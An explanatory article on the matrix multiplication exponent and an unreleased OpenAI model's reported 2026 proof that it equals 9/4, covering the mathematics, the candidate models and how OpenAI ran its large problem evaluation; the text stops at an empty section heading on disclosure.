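# How OpenAI's AI model proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4

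## What the matrix multiplication exponent is and what was proved

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), measures how fast the work of multiplying two square matrices has to grow as the matrices get larger. Its value has been an open question since 1969, when the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method faster than the textbook one. For the next 57 years, mathematicians knew only that ω lay between 2 and an upper bound that they slowly lowered. On 24 November 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a 111-page paper, written by one of its unreleased models, which proves that ω is exactly 9/4.

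A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B means filling in a third n-by-n table, C. To get the entry in row i and column k of C, take row i of A and column k of B, multiply them number by number, and add up the n products. There are n² entries to fill, and each one costs n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so this schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. For 2-by-2 matrices, Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, writes out all four entries:

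- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

That makes eight products, 2³, no two of them alike. It is not at all obvious that anyone could manage with fewer.

### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's method uses seven multiplications. It adds or subtracts entries before multiplying, so that a product can contribute to more than one entry of C, and the unwanted terms cancel when the products are combined. Each row of the table below gives one product, whose two factors are in the second and third columns. The last column lists the entries of C that the product is added to or subtracted from.

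| Product | From A | From B | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | +c₁₁, +c₂₂ |
| M₂ | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | +c₂₁, −c₂₂ |
| M₃ | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | +c₁₂, +c₂₂ |
| M₄ | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | +c₁₁, +c₂₁ |
| M₅ | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | −c₁₁, +c₁₂ |
| M₆ | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | +c₂₂ |
| M₇ | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | +c₁₁ |

The entry c₁₂ is the easiest to check. It equals M₃ + M₅, which is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

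For a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices this is not worthwhile, since it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. It saves work when applied repeatedly to large matrices. In every product in the table, the factor from A is on the left and the factor from B is on the right, and the cancellations never depend on swapping them, so the formulas still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. An algorithm can therefore cut each of two large matrices into four square blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and multiply the two matrices with seven block products instead of eight. Each block product is a smaller matrix multiplication, so the same method applies to it, and so on down to single numbers.

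Each halving of n multiplies the number of products by 7, compared with 8 in the schoolbook method. For n = 1,024, which takes ten halvings, this gives 7¹⁰, or about 282 million multiplications, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. In general, the count is n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.807. The extra additions don't change this exponent, because each round adds a number of them proportional to n², which grows more slowly than the number of multiplications.

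### Bounds, circuits and tensors

Once the power was known to be below 3, the question was how low it could go. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied using O(n^(ω+ε)) arithmetic operations. The definition includes ε because a sequence of improving methods may approach an exponent without any of them reaching it.

Strassen's method proves that ω is at most 2.807. This is an upper bound, and a single working method is enough to establish one. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no possible method can beat a given exponent, including methods nobody has thought of. An easy lower bound is that ω is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries and writing them down takes n² steps.

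A proof about all methods needs a definition of a method, and the usual one is an arithmetic circuit. This is a fixed list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and sometimes divisions that computes the outputs from the inputs. Strassen's scheme for 2-by-2 matrices is a circuit with 25 operations, seven of them multiplications. Each operation counts as one step, whatever the size of the numbers.

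Much of the theory works with tensors, which here are three-dimensional tables of numbers. One such table encodes the multiplication of two matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices, the first direction of the table runs over the four entries of A, the second over the four entries of B and the third over the four entries of C, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A cell holds a 1 if the schoolbook formula for its entry of C contains the product of its entries of A and B, and a 0 otherwise. Eight cells hold a 1, one for each schoolbook product.

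Each row of Strassen's table also describes a simple three-dimensional table. The row gives three lists of coefficients, one each for A, B and C, and each cell of the simple table holds the product of the three matching coefficients. For M₁ all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), which puts a 1 into eight cells. Only two of those belong there (a₁₁b₁₁ in c₁₁ and a₂₂b₂₂ in c₂₂), and the other six rows cancel the rest. The seven simple tables add up to exactly the table for matrix multiplication. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it, so Strassen's scheme shows that the rank here is at most 7. The rank is exactly 7, because no scheme for 2-by-2 matrices uses only six multiplications.

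If m-by-m matrices can be multiplied with r products, so that the rank is at most r, then the same repetition as before shows that ω is at most log r divided by log m. In Strassen's case, the 2-by-2 product has rank at most 7, so ω < 2.808 (Chan, 2020, *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*).

This also works in the other direction, which matters for the lower bound. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines ω first by counting operations, as above, and then by rank. As the matrix size doubles from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and so on, the rank grows in the long run by a factor of 2^ω per doubling. The schoolbook method shows that this factor is at most 8, and a short argument shows that it is at least 4. Laying the slices of the 4 × 4 × 4 table side by side gives an ordinary matrix with four independent rows, which a sum of fewer than four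 simple products could not produce. Larger sizes behave in the same way, so 2 ≤ ω ≤ 3. For n-by-n matrices the flattened table has only n² rows, so this argument can never show that more than n² products are necessary.

Rank and circuit size are different measures, because a circuit can reuse intermediate results in ways that a sum of simple products does not allow. For three-dimensional tables such as this one, the difference becomes negligible as the matrices grow, so counting all the operations gives the same ω as counting only the products. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the two measures can differ substantially for tensors with more than three dimensions.

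### What people knew before September 2026

The upper bound fell quickly at first. Victor Pan reached 2.796 in 1978 and Arnold Schönhage reached 2.522 in 1981. In 1986 Strassen introduced the laser method, which starts from a tensor that takes few operations to compute, raises it to a high power, and extracts many separate matrix multiplications from the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), this method lowered the bound to 2.48. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd refined it and had lowered the bound to 2.3755 by 1990.

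Over the next 36 years, the upper bound fell by only about 0.004, to 2.371177. This was the last record set with the laser method, and Zhou takes it as the starting point for the events of autumn 2026.

Part of the reason was known by 2015, when Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved limits on the laser method. According to the problem page *Matrix Multiplication*, analysing powers of the tensor that Coppersmith and Winograd had used could never bring the bound below 2.3725, and a broad class of generalisations could not bring it below about 2.3078. Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got slightly below the first limit in 2022 by using a variant it did not cover. A bound much below 2.3 would need a different method.

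Lower bounds were in a worse state, because none that had been proved by the summer of 2026 ruled out ω = 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the example of Markus Bläser's result that about 2.5n² products are necessary. A method that used 3n² operations would satisfy this bound and still have exponent 2. Ran Raz had proved a bound that grows like n² log n for circuits that use only constants of limited size, but a logarithmic factor doesn't change the exponent either.

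Most people who worked on the problem thought that ω = 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about "exponent two" to a sense of "how the world should be", which seems a fair description, given how little evidence there was either way. More concrete hopes came from Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Chris Umans, who had recast fast multiplication in terms of finite groups and stated conjectures about groups that would imply ω = 2. Cohn, Umans and five other mathematicians later refuted several of these conjectures.

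### The theorem of 24 November

The November paper proves that ω = 9/4 over every field. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rational, real or complex numbers, or the whole numbers modulo a prime. Covering every field is a substantial part of the result, because the definition of ω does not guarantee that its value is the same over all of them. Strassen's formulas work over any field because they use only the coefficients 1 and −1, but another method might, for example, need to divide by 2, which is impossible modulo 2.

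The theorem also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Maier reports that, for every n ≥ 2, any circuit that computes the n-by-n product needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, not counting additions.

The second statement follows from the exponent. If a scheme like Strassen's multiplies n-by-n matrices with r products, applying it recursively gives a method with exponent log r divided by log n. Since no exponent below 9/4 is possible, r must be at least n^(9/4). General circuits can also mix entries of A and B in the same factor, or divide. A standard conversion turns any circuit with L multiplications and divisions into a scheme with at most 2L products, so L must be at least one half of n^(9/4).

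The lower bound is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 the formula gives 3 after rounding up, while a Strassen-type scheme needs 7 products. Up to n = 16 the bound is no better than n². It overtakes Bläser's lower bound of 2.5n² only at around n = 625, and at n = 1,000 it is 2.8 million, compared with Bläser's 2.5 million. The ratio of the new bound to Bläser's keeps growing in proportion to n^(1/4), which no earlier lower bound for general circuits had achieved.

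The theorem implies that each time n doubles, the rank of the n × n matrix multiplication tensor grows, in the long run, by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.76. The factor is 7 for Strassen's algorithm, and it would be 4 if ω were 2, as some had hoped. The theorem also disproves every conjecture that implies ω = 2, including those about finite groups. Inverting a matrix and computing its determinant have the same exponent as multiplication, so their exponent is also 9/4.

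In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written the day after the release, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described two shocks. One was that the answer to a central mystery of algorithms turned out to be a rational number. (Nothing about the earlier bounds, log₂ 7 and 2.371177, had suggested a simple fraction.) The bigger shock was that anybody, or anything, could prove a lower bound above 2. Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The P versus NP question, the best-known open problem in the field, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

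Aaronson had been in a minority in doubting that ω = 2. Over the years colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence in that value. Aaronson had no strong argument for a larger one, and was sceptical only because there was no strong argument for 2 either.

### What the numbers mean

The table compares the growth rates at n = 1,000, with all constant factors left out.

| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Value at n = 1,000 | Factor when n doubles |
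|---|---|---|---|
| n² | writing down the answer | 1 million | 4 |
| n^2.25 | the November theorem | 5.6 million | 4.76 |
| n^2.371 | the record before September 2026 | 13 million | 5.17 |
| n^2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 264 million | 7 |
| n³ | the schoolbook method | 1 billion | 8 |

These figures describe how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. They do not give an actual program's operation count, let alone its running time, because ω ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

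Even Strassen's method needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method only when the matrices are large. Applied recursively down to single numbers, it takes about 281 million multiplications and additions at n = 512, compared with 268 million for the schoolbook method. At n = 1,024 it takes fewer, 1.97 billion compared with 2.15 billion. Working programs do better by switching to the schoolbook method once the blocks are small. The methods behind the later records have never been practical, since they would be faster only for matrices far too large for existing computers. Maier expects no change in practical computing from the new theorem either. The theorem does affect theory, because many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra have running times stated in terms of ω, and those expressions now have a definite value.

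### From 2.371 to 9/4 in two months

The two halves of the result came separately, the upper bound first. A manuscript by OpenAI dated 24 September 2026 lowered the upper bound over the complex numbers to below 2.258, more than 0.11 below the laser-method record and well below the 2.3078 limit. It used a new approach based on multiplying polynomials.

A second manuscript, dated 2 October, improved this to 9/4, again over the complex numbers. OpenAI released it on 6 October in a large collection of results from many areas, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. OpenAI groups papers about one main result into a "result family", and the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists this result as family 107. Several mathematicians soon simplified or extended the argument, and on 9 November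 Doğan and colleagues published a version that holds over every field.

At that point ω was known to be at least 2 and at most 9/4. The paper of 24 November proved the matching lower bound of 9/4 by showing that a faster method would let certain networks of tensors be computed with less work than they require. OpenAI released it with a formalisation in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

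## Which OpenAI model found the proof

OpenAI credits the proof to a model that it has not named. The paper is in the company's public GitHub repository, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, quotes OpenAI as attributing the manuscripts there to "an unnamed internal OpenAI model". The paper's author line lists only the company's name. Nobody had published a name for the model by 5 December, when Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, still used OpenAI's phrase.

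The most likely candidate is the model that OpenAI began training on 28 August and used in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, or a later version of it. OpenAI's own statements nearly confirm this for the two earlier papers on the upper bound, but for the November paper it is an inference.

### The model behind the upper bound

OpenAI credited the collection of 6 October, including both papers on the upper bound, to an "internal frontier model". It linked those words to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an account of a proof the company had released four weeks earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that, under these equations, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

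Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, stated outright the next day that the two models are the same, which the link had only implied. OpenAI's wording also suggests a single model, since the company promised in October to release "the model that produced these results", in the singular.

Most of what outsiders know about this model comes from the September account. Training began on 28 August. By 1 September OpenAI had seen what it called a "step change in performance", and it set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. During the effort, OpenAI switched the agents to a version of the model that had trained for longer. Training was still continuing when the company announced the result on 8 September.

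Four days is a very short time to train a record-breaking model. The first stage of training a large language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text and normally takes weeks or months. So 28 August was probably the start of a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not said which stage it meant. If it is right, the new model may have been built on the same pretrained model as an older OpenAI product, and we cannot tell from the date alone how much of it was new.

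The two upper-bound manuscripts are dated 27 and 35 days after training began. OpenAI did not identify in its 6 October announcement which version of the model wrote either one.

Press coverage adds little independent evidence about the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) and Smithsonian magazine both quote OpenAI's description of it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI's September post gives no benchmark scores to support the comparison.

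### The same model in November, or a later one

As Maier points out, the November paper belongs to the same collection as the October results. OpenAI uses one description for the source of the whole collection. This is the main reason to think the same model wrote the November paper, but I would not put much weight on it.

The repository held 722 manuscripts after the October release alone. Such a general description would still be true if OpenAI had since switched to another unnamed internal model.

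The timing suggests that a later version of the model found the proof. The November paper was released 53 days after the manuscript of 2 October, although the proof itself may be older than the release. In September OpenAI had moved its agents to a further-trained version within days, so it would be odd for it to return to an early-October version in November. Whether a further-trained version counts as the same model is partly a matter of definition. OpenAI treated it as the same one in September, when it wrote of a "further trained version of our internal model".

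An entirely new model would also be consistent with everything OpenAI has disclosed about the November paper. The theorem's difficulty does not show which possibility is correct, since a harder result may come from a stronger model, more computing time or a better choice of problem.

### Astra and its successors

Three other OpenAI models are easy to confuse with this one, partly because they all have the name Astra.

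In August OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Like the model behind the November paper, it was unreleased at the time. One of the ten results also concerned arithmetic circuits. It was a set of lower bounds for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.

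The Navier–Stokes model is a poor match because OpenAI began training it only on 28 August, whereas it had found, written up and formalised the ten results by the August announcement. The company also called that model new and ranked it well above GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the difference in results may be due to budget. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success and had not solved any Millennium Prize problem. A month later the new model solved one. But Brown also said that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem, and the tokens needed for all ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000 at the company's public prices. The Navier–Stokes effort was far larger than that.

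One also can't identify a model by the problems it solves. According to Mowshowitz, within 24 hours the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had solved five of the same ten problems with his own company's model, Claude Fable.

GPT-6 Astra, the public version, is the easiest to rule out. On 6 October OpenAI was still working on releasing the model behind the collection, and in November it described the model as unnamed and internal. OpenAI is unlikely to have written either about a model it already offered to customers. GPT-6 Astra also had a separate job in the September project. After the internal model's agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

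GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to rule out. It came out in mid-November, about six weeks after OpenAI promised to release the October model and a week before the paper on the lower bound. It could conceivably be that model under a product name. OpenAI still attributed the papers to an unnamed internal model after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but it had used that description since October and may not have updated it.

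Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra did not suggest a great leap. In a blog entry of 17 November, the programmer Simon Willison described the buzz as mixed and noted that the model scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. He also passed on complaints that it communicated confusingly (Willison, 2026). This is weak evidence, because a model can be exceptional at mathematics and still frustrate its users. OpenAI published a more useful chart the following week.

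### The internal model on OpenAI's chart

On 22 November, two days before the paper came out, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of the company's progress in pretraining. Pachocki argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures cover OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

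Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text a probability based on the text before it. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower figure means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%.

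The chart plots GPT-6.2 Astra and "an internal model" as separate points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, excludes the internal model from its trend line and marks it with a hollow square. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the internal model.

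So when the November paper came out, OpenAI had an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. That model, rather than GPT-6.2 Astra, may have written the paper. But OpenAI has not linked the point on the chart to the proof, and the point could belong to a newer model that was not involved.

Pachocki does mention mathematics in the post. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47%, "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) lists this model as unnamed too. The internal Astra of August and the Navier–Stokes model of September both produced results that fit the description, so the remark could refer to either one, or to both if they were built on the same base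 model.

Perplexity cannot identify a model, because it does not reflect what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart and later training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable.

### What kind of model it is

OpenAI's statements suggest that the model is general-purpose. In September the company reported "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics", which implies that it tested other subjects too. It also presented the Navier–Stokes result as a sign of "what to expect from upcoming models", and the public could learn little about those from a system built only to prove theorems. In October it called the model a frontier model, the industry's usual term for the most capable general models.

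The model may still have been trained heavily on mathematical problems. The September and October posts do not give its size, design or training data.

The model can work with tools. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI let the agents run code and read a stored copy of the internet. That effort had its own set-up, so it does not show which tools the model had when it worked on matrix multiplication. OpenAI's post of 6 October does not mention tools.

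### Whether OpenAI will release it

OpenAI did not promise a release in September. It wrote that it was focusing on understanding the model and would use what it learned to decide how fast to pursue further advances. It added that building AI systems that people can steer and hold to account "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

By 6 October OpenAI had changed its position. It wrote that it wanted to give scientists the most advanced capabilities directly and was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results", but it set no date. A week earlier, mathematicians advising the company had asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models. A public release would at least partly address their objection.

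The promise covers the model behind the October collection. If a later version or a different model proved the lower bound, OpenAI could keep its promise without releasing the model that wrote the November paper. On 5 December Faisal still described that model as unreleased, so outside mathematicians cannot yet check whether it can find the proof again.

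## How the problem was posed and the model run

Outsiders who wanted the model to find the proof again would need to know what OpenAI asked it to do and how long it worked. OpenAI's fullest description of its procedure covers the collection of 6 October. The company gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent (a running instance of the model). Nothing as specific is public about the November paper. The October procedure is the best available guide to how the model proved the lower bound, though OpenAI may well have used a different procedure.

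### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

The 4,000 problems, a figure Constantin takes from OpenAI's repository, were part of an evaluation of what a new model can do. This suggests that ω was one entry on a long list, and that the October upper bound did not come from a special project on matrix multiplication. It is unclear how OpenAI compiled the list, but it must have been broad, because the results come from most areas of mathematics.

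"One prompt" means that nobody gave the agent hints or corrections while it worked. The agent still took many steps before it delivered a manuscript. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 result families.

OpenAI made the statement about single prompts to Scientific American, and other news outlets repeated it with slightly different strength. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, applies it to "most results" and Constantin to nearly every paper. These reports do not confirm one another, because they all rely on OpenAI's statement. Scientific American wrote more cautiously that this "would be a striking difference" from the way OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

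Constantin names two results that did not follow the standard procedure: a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Matrix multiplication is not among them, so OpenAI's general description should cover both papers on the upper bound.

But there are two papers, eight days apart. Each may have come from one prompt to one agent, though it is hard to see how a single short run could have produced both. OpenAI may have set the same problem twice and got a better answer the second time. Or it may have given the second agent the first agent's paper and asked for an improvement. In that case the second prompt would have contained a record-breaking argument, and it would be rather misleading to say that the model got to 9/4 from "a single prompt".

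### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

OpenAI posed 4,000 problems, and the published results form 372 families. One family may answer several of the problems, or a question that was not on the list, so the ratio of 372 to 4,000, 9.3%, is not the share of problems that the model solved.

Many of the families were also not fully solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of 4,000. Matrix multiplication, for example, was one of the 372 in October, when the model had proved only an upper bound.

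The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI may have held back results that were minor or that it was still checking. The figure could also be lower if some of the proofs without a computer check turn out to be wrong. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were, because the same model would have very different success rates on famous conjectures and on minor questions left open in recent papers. Leech and colleagues compare the October figure with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. For the ten results of August, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a rate of 2%. These rates don't show that the model became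 five times better between August and October, or that it had once been five times better still.

Leech and colleagues also report that the collection contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, about twice the share for the whole list. This is at least some evidence that the model did not succeed mainly on obscure questions, although people choosing what to publish would favour well-known ones.

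### How many attempts

In its statement, OpenAI also doesn't specify how many times the model tried each problem. If an agent has a one in ten chance of solving a problem, and OpenAI runs ten agents on it separately with the same prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A successful paper would still have come from one prompt to one agent, and the failed attempts would not appear anywhere.

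The company has worked in roughly this way before. In early 2026 it took part in First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had put to AI systems. For some problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The model also went back and forth with ChatGPT to verify the proofs and improve their format and style. OpenAI called the process a sprint and admitted that it was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

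This would not make the proofs any less valid, but it matters for judging how reliably the model can solve such problems, or what a solution really costs.

### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI says the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service. This figure measures the amount of computing, not the time an agent took to finish. OpenAI has described earlier Pro models as following several lines of reasoning in parallel, so an hour of Pro thinking can include more than an hour's work on a single line.

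Leech and colleagues convert the figure "very roughly" into 1 to 20 million tokens and, even more roughly, into $100 to $1,000.

It is not clear whether the three-hour average includes failed runs. OpenAI described it as an average per result, which suggests that it covers only runs that produced one. If all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, compared with about 1,100 hours for the 372 results alone. By Leech and colleagues' dollar estimates, the whole evaluation would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published family. Repeated attempts would raise the cost.

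Willison (2026) had raised the same point in a blog entry of 1 August about the ten results that OpenAI had just released. Willison understood OpenAI to be reporting a cost of less than $2,000 for each result, while Mowshowitz took $2,000 to be the cost of all ten together. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October OpenAI did at least publish the number of problems it had tried.

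OpenAI's October announcement does not give a separate figure for matrix multiplication. If 372 results averaged three hours, they used about 1,100 hours in total, and no single result can have used more than that. The matrix multiplication bound could therefore have taken hundreds of times the average, as long as most other results took less, but it could not have taken a run on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort.

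Scientific American put the cost of that effort, with its 10,000 agents, at millions of dollars in computing power. Even $2 million would be 2,000 times the highest estimate for an average October result. Leech and colleagues conclude that the October average rules out swarms of this size, and the arithmetic supports this for the collection as a whole. They make an exception for the zeta function result, inferring that it needed far more than three hours because OpenAI had set it apart from the standard procedure.

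OpenAI also seems to have intervened less in October. In September it had switched its agents to a better version of the model partway through, but it says that in October it mostly gave an agent a problem and waited. If that is accurate, OpenAI went from one famous problem at enormous expense to hundreds of results at the price of a laptop or less in a month, although most of those results were surely easier than Navier–Stokes.

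### What is known about the November run

OpenAI published these figures seven weeks before the November paper, for a different set of results, so none of them necessarily applies to the lower bound.

No prompt for the November paper has surfaced, so we do not know what OpenAI asked for. It could have asked the model to determine ω, to prove any lower bound above 2, or to prove that ω is exactly 9/4. The last request would have helped the model a great deal, because it would have known to look for a lower bound above 2 and to stop at 9/4. Most mathematicians believed that ω was 2, and someone working from that belief would have spent years looking for faster methods.

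The model probably knew of the upper bound of 9/4, which had been public for weeks by November and was an obvious value to test. The paper's structure also suggests this. Its main theorem is an equality, so it needs both the upper and the lower bound, but according to Maier, most of its 111 pages are about compressing tensor networks, which serves the lower bound. The model must therefore have taken the upper bound from existing work or found a short proof of its own. The first is more likely, since the October argument and its extensions were already available. That leaves open whether someone put them in the prompt or the agent looked them up.

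Faisal says nobody asked the model to prove one of the paper's results, a lower bound for the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The paper proves this bound on the way to its main theorem, and the bound answers an old question about circuits. If Faisal is right, the request was about matrix multiplication and the model chose this route itself. That fits the paper's title and focus, but confirming it would require seeing the prompt.

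It is also unclear whether a single agent did all the work. Maier notes that the proof depends on companion papers that OpenAI released on the same day. This fits the October procedure, because OpenAI's statement was about papers, and a family often had more than one. But someone or something had to decide which intermediate results to prove. It could have been one agent that planned the whole argument and wrote it up in several parts, or a person who saw a gap in a first draft and set a second agent to fill it. In the second case, the person made a real contribution to the proof, even though a model wrote every page.

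The paper's length is little guide to how much computing was behind it. A page of dense mathematics is very roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, so 111 pages would be at most about 170,000. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October run produced at least a million tokens, so an ordinary run had room for a paper this long. Finding the argument would have been harder than writing it out, and for that the zeta function result may be a better comparison than the average run. It was also a major theorem with a very long proof, at 199 pages, and it is one of the two results for which OpenAI departed from its standard procedure.

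A summary of the model's reasoning would settle some of this. OpenAI published ten such summaries with the October collection. One of them may cover the upper bound, but the announcement does not name the ten results. If OpenAI had picked them at random from 372 families, the chance of including matrix multiplication would have been under 3%, but it probably chose prominent results, which would make the chance much higher. None of the ten covers the lower bound, which came later and rests on quite different arguments from the upper bound.

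### A search without a score

Two earlier AI systems had made well-known progress on matrix multiplication, but they searched for something much more limited than a proof about all possible methods.

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, turned the search for schemes like Strassen's into a single-player game. The board is the three-dimensional table that encodes the multiplication. On each move, the player subtracts one simple table from the board, aiming to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. A game that ends after r moves gives a scheme with r products. Strassen's scheme corresponds to a game of seven moves, the fewest possible, on the 4 × 4 × 4 board for 2-by-2 matrices.

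For 4-by-4 matrices, each move in the game consists of three lists of 16 coefficients, and AlphaTensor allowed five values for each, so there are more than 10³³ possible moves at every turn. A neural network learned to suggest promising moves and to estimate how many more moves a position would need, while a search procedure looked ahead from the best candidates. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 products for 4-by-4 matrices. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, which works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

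AlphaEvolve, released by Google DeepMind in 2025, used language models but still depended on a score. A language model proposed changes to a computer program, a second program ran and graded the new version, and the best versions went into the prompts for the next round. For matrix multiplication, the programs being improved searched for schemes, and they got better grades for finding schemes with fewer products. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 products for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers.

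Applied recursively, AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme for 4-by-4 matrices gives an exponent of about 2.777, and AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme gives about 2.792. Both beat Strassen's exponent but are still far above the laser method's 2.371. To match that record, a 4-by-4 scheme would have to use at most 26 products. Larger matrices might allow better exponents, but the tensor for n-by-n matrices has n⁶ entries, which is 4,096 at n = 4 and a million at n = 10, so searching for explicit schemes soon becomes impractical.

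This kind of search can only produce upper bounds. If AlphaTensor fails to find a 46-product scheme, there may be none, or it may have missed one. For a lower bound, there is no list of candidates to grade, and an incomplete proof doesn't establish part of the answer. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't measure how promising an unfinished idea is.

A reasoning model has no score of that kind while it works. It writes a long text of intermediate steps before it gives its answer, and in that text it can propose a lemma, test it on a small case and go back if it fails. Training has made it better at picking promising ideas. This describes such models in general, and OpenAI has not shown how the search for the November proof went. The search may have been a long series of failures followed by one good idea, or a fairly direct development of something already in the literature.

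The October collection suggests that the model could do much more than search for examples. Counterexamples are the results most like AlphaTensor's, because a program can often test a candidate. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a statement about all cases, as a lower bound on ω does.

### The dispute over disclosure

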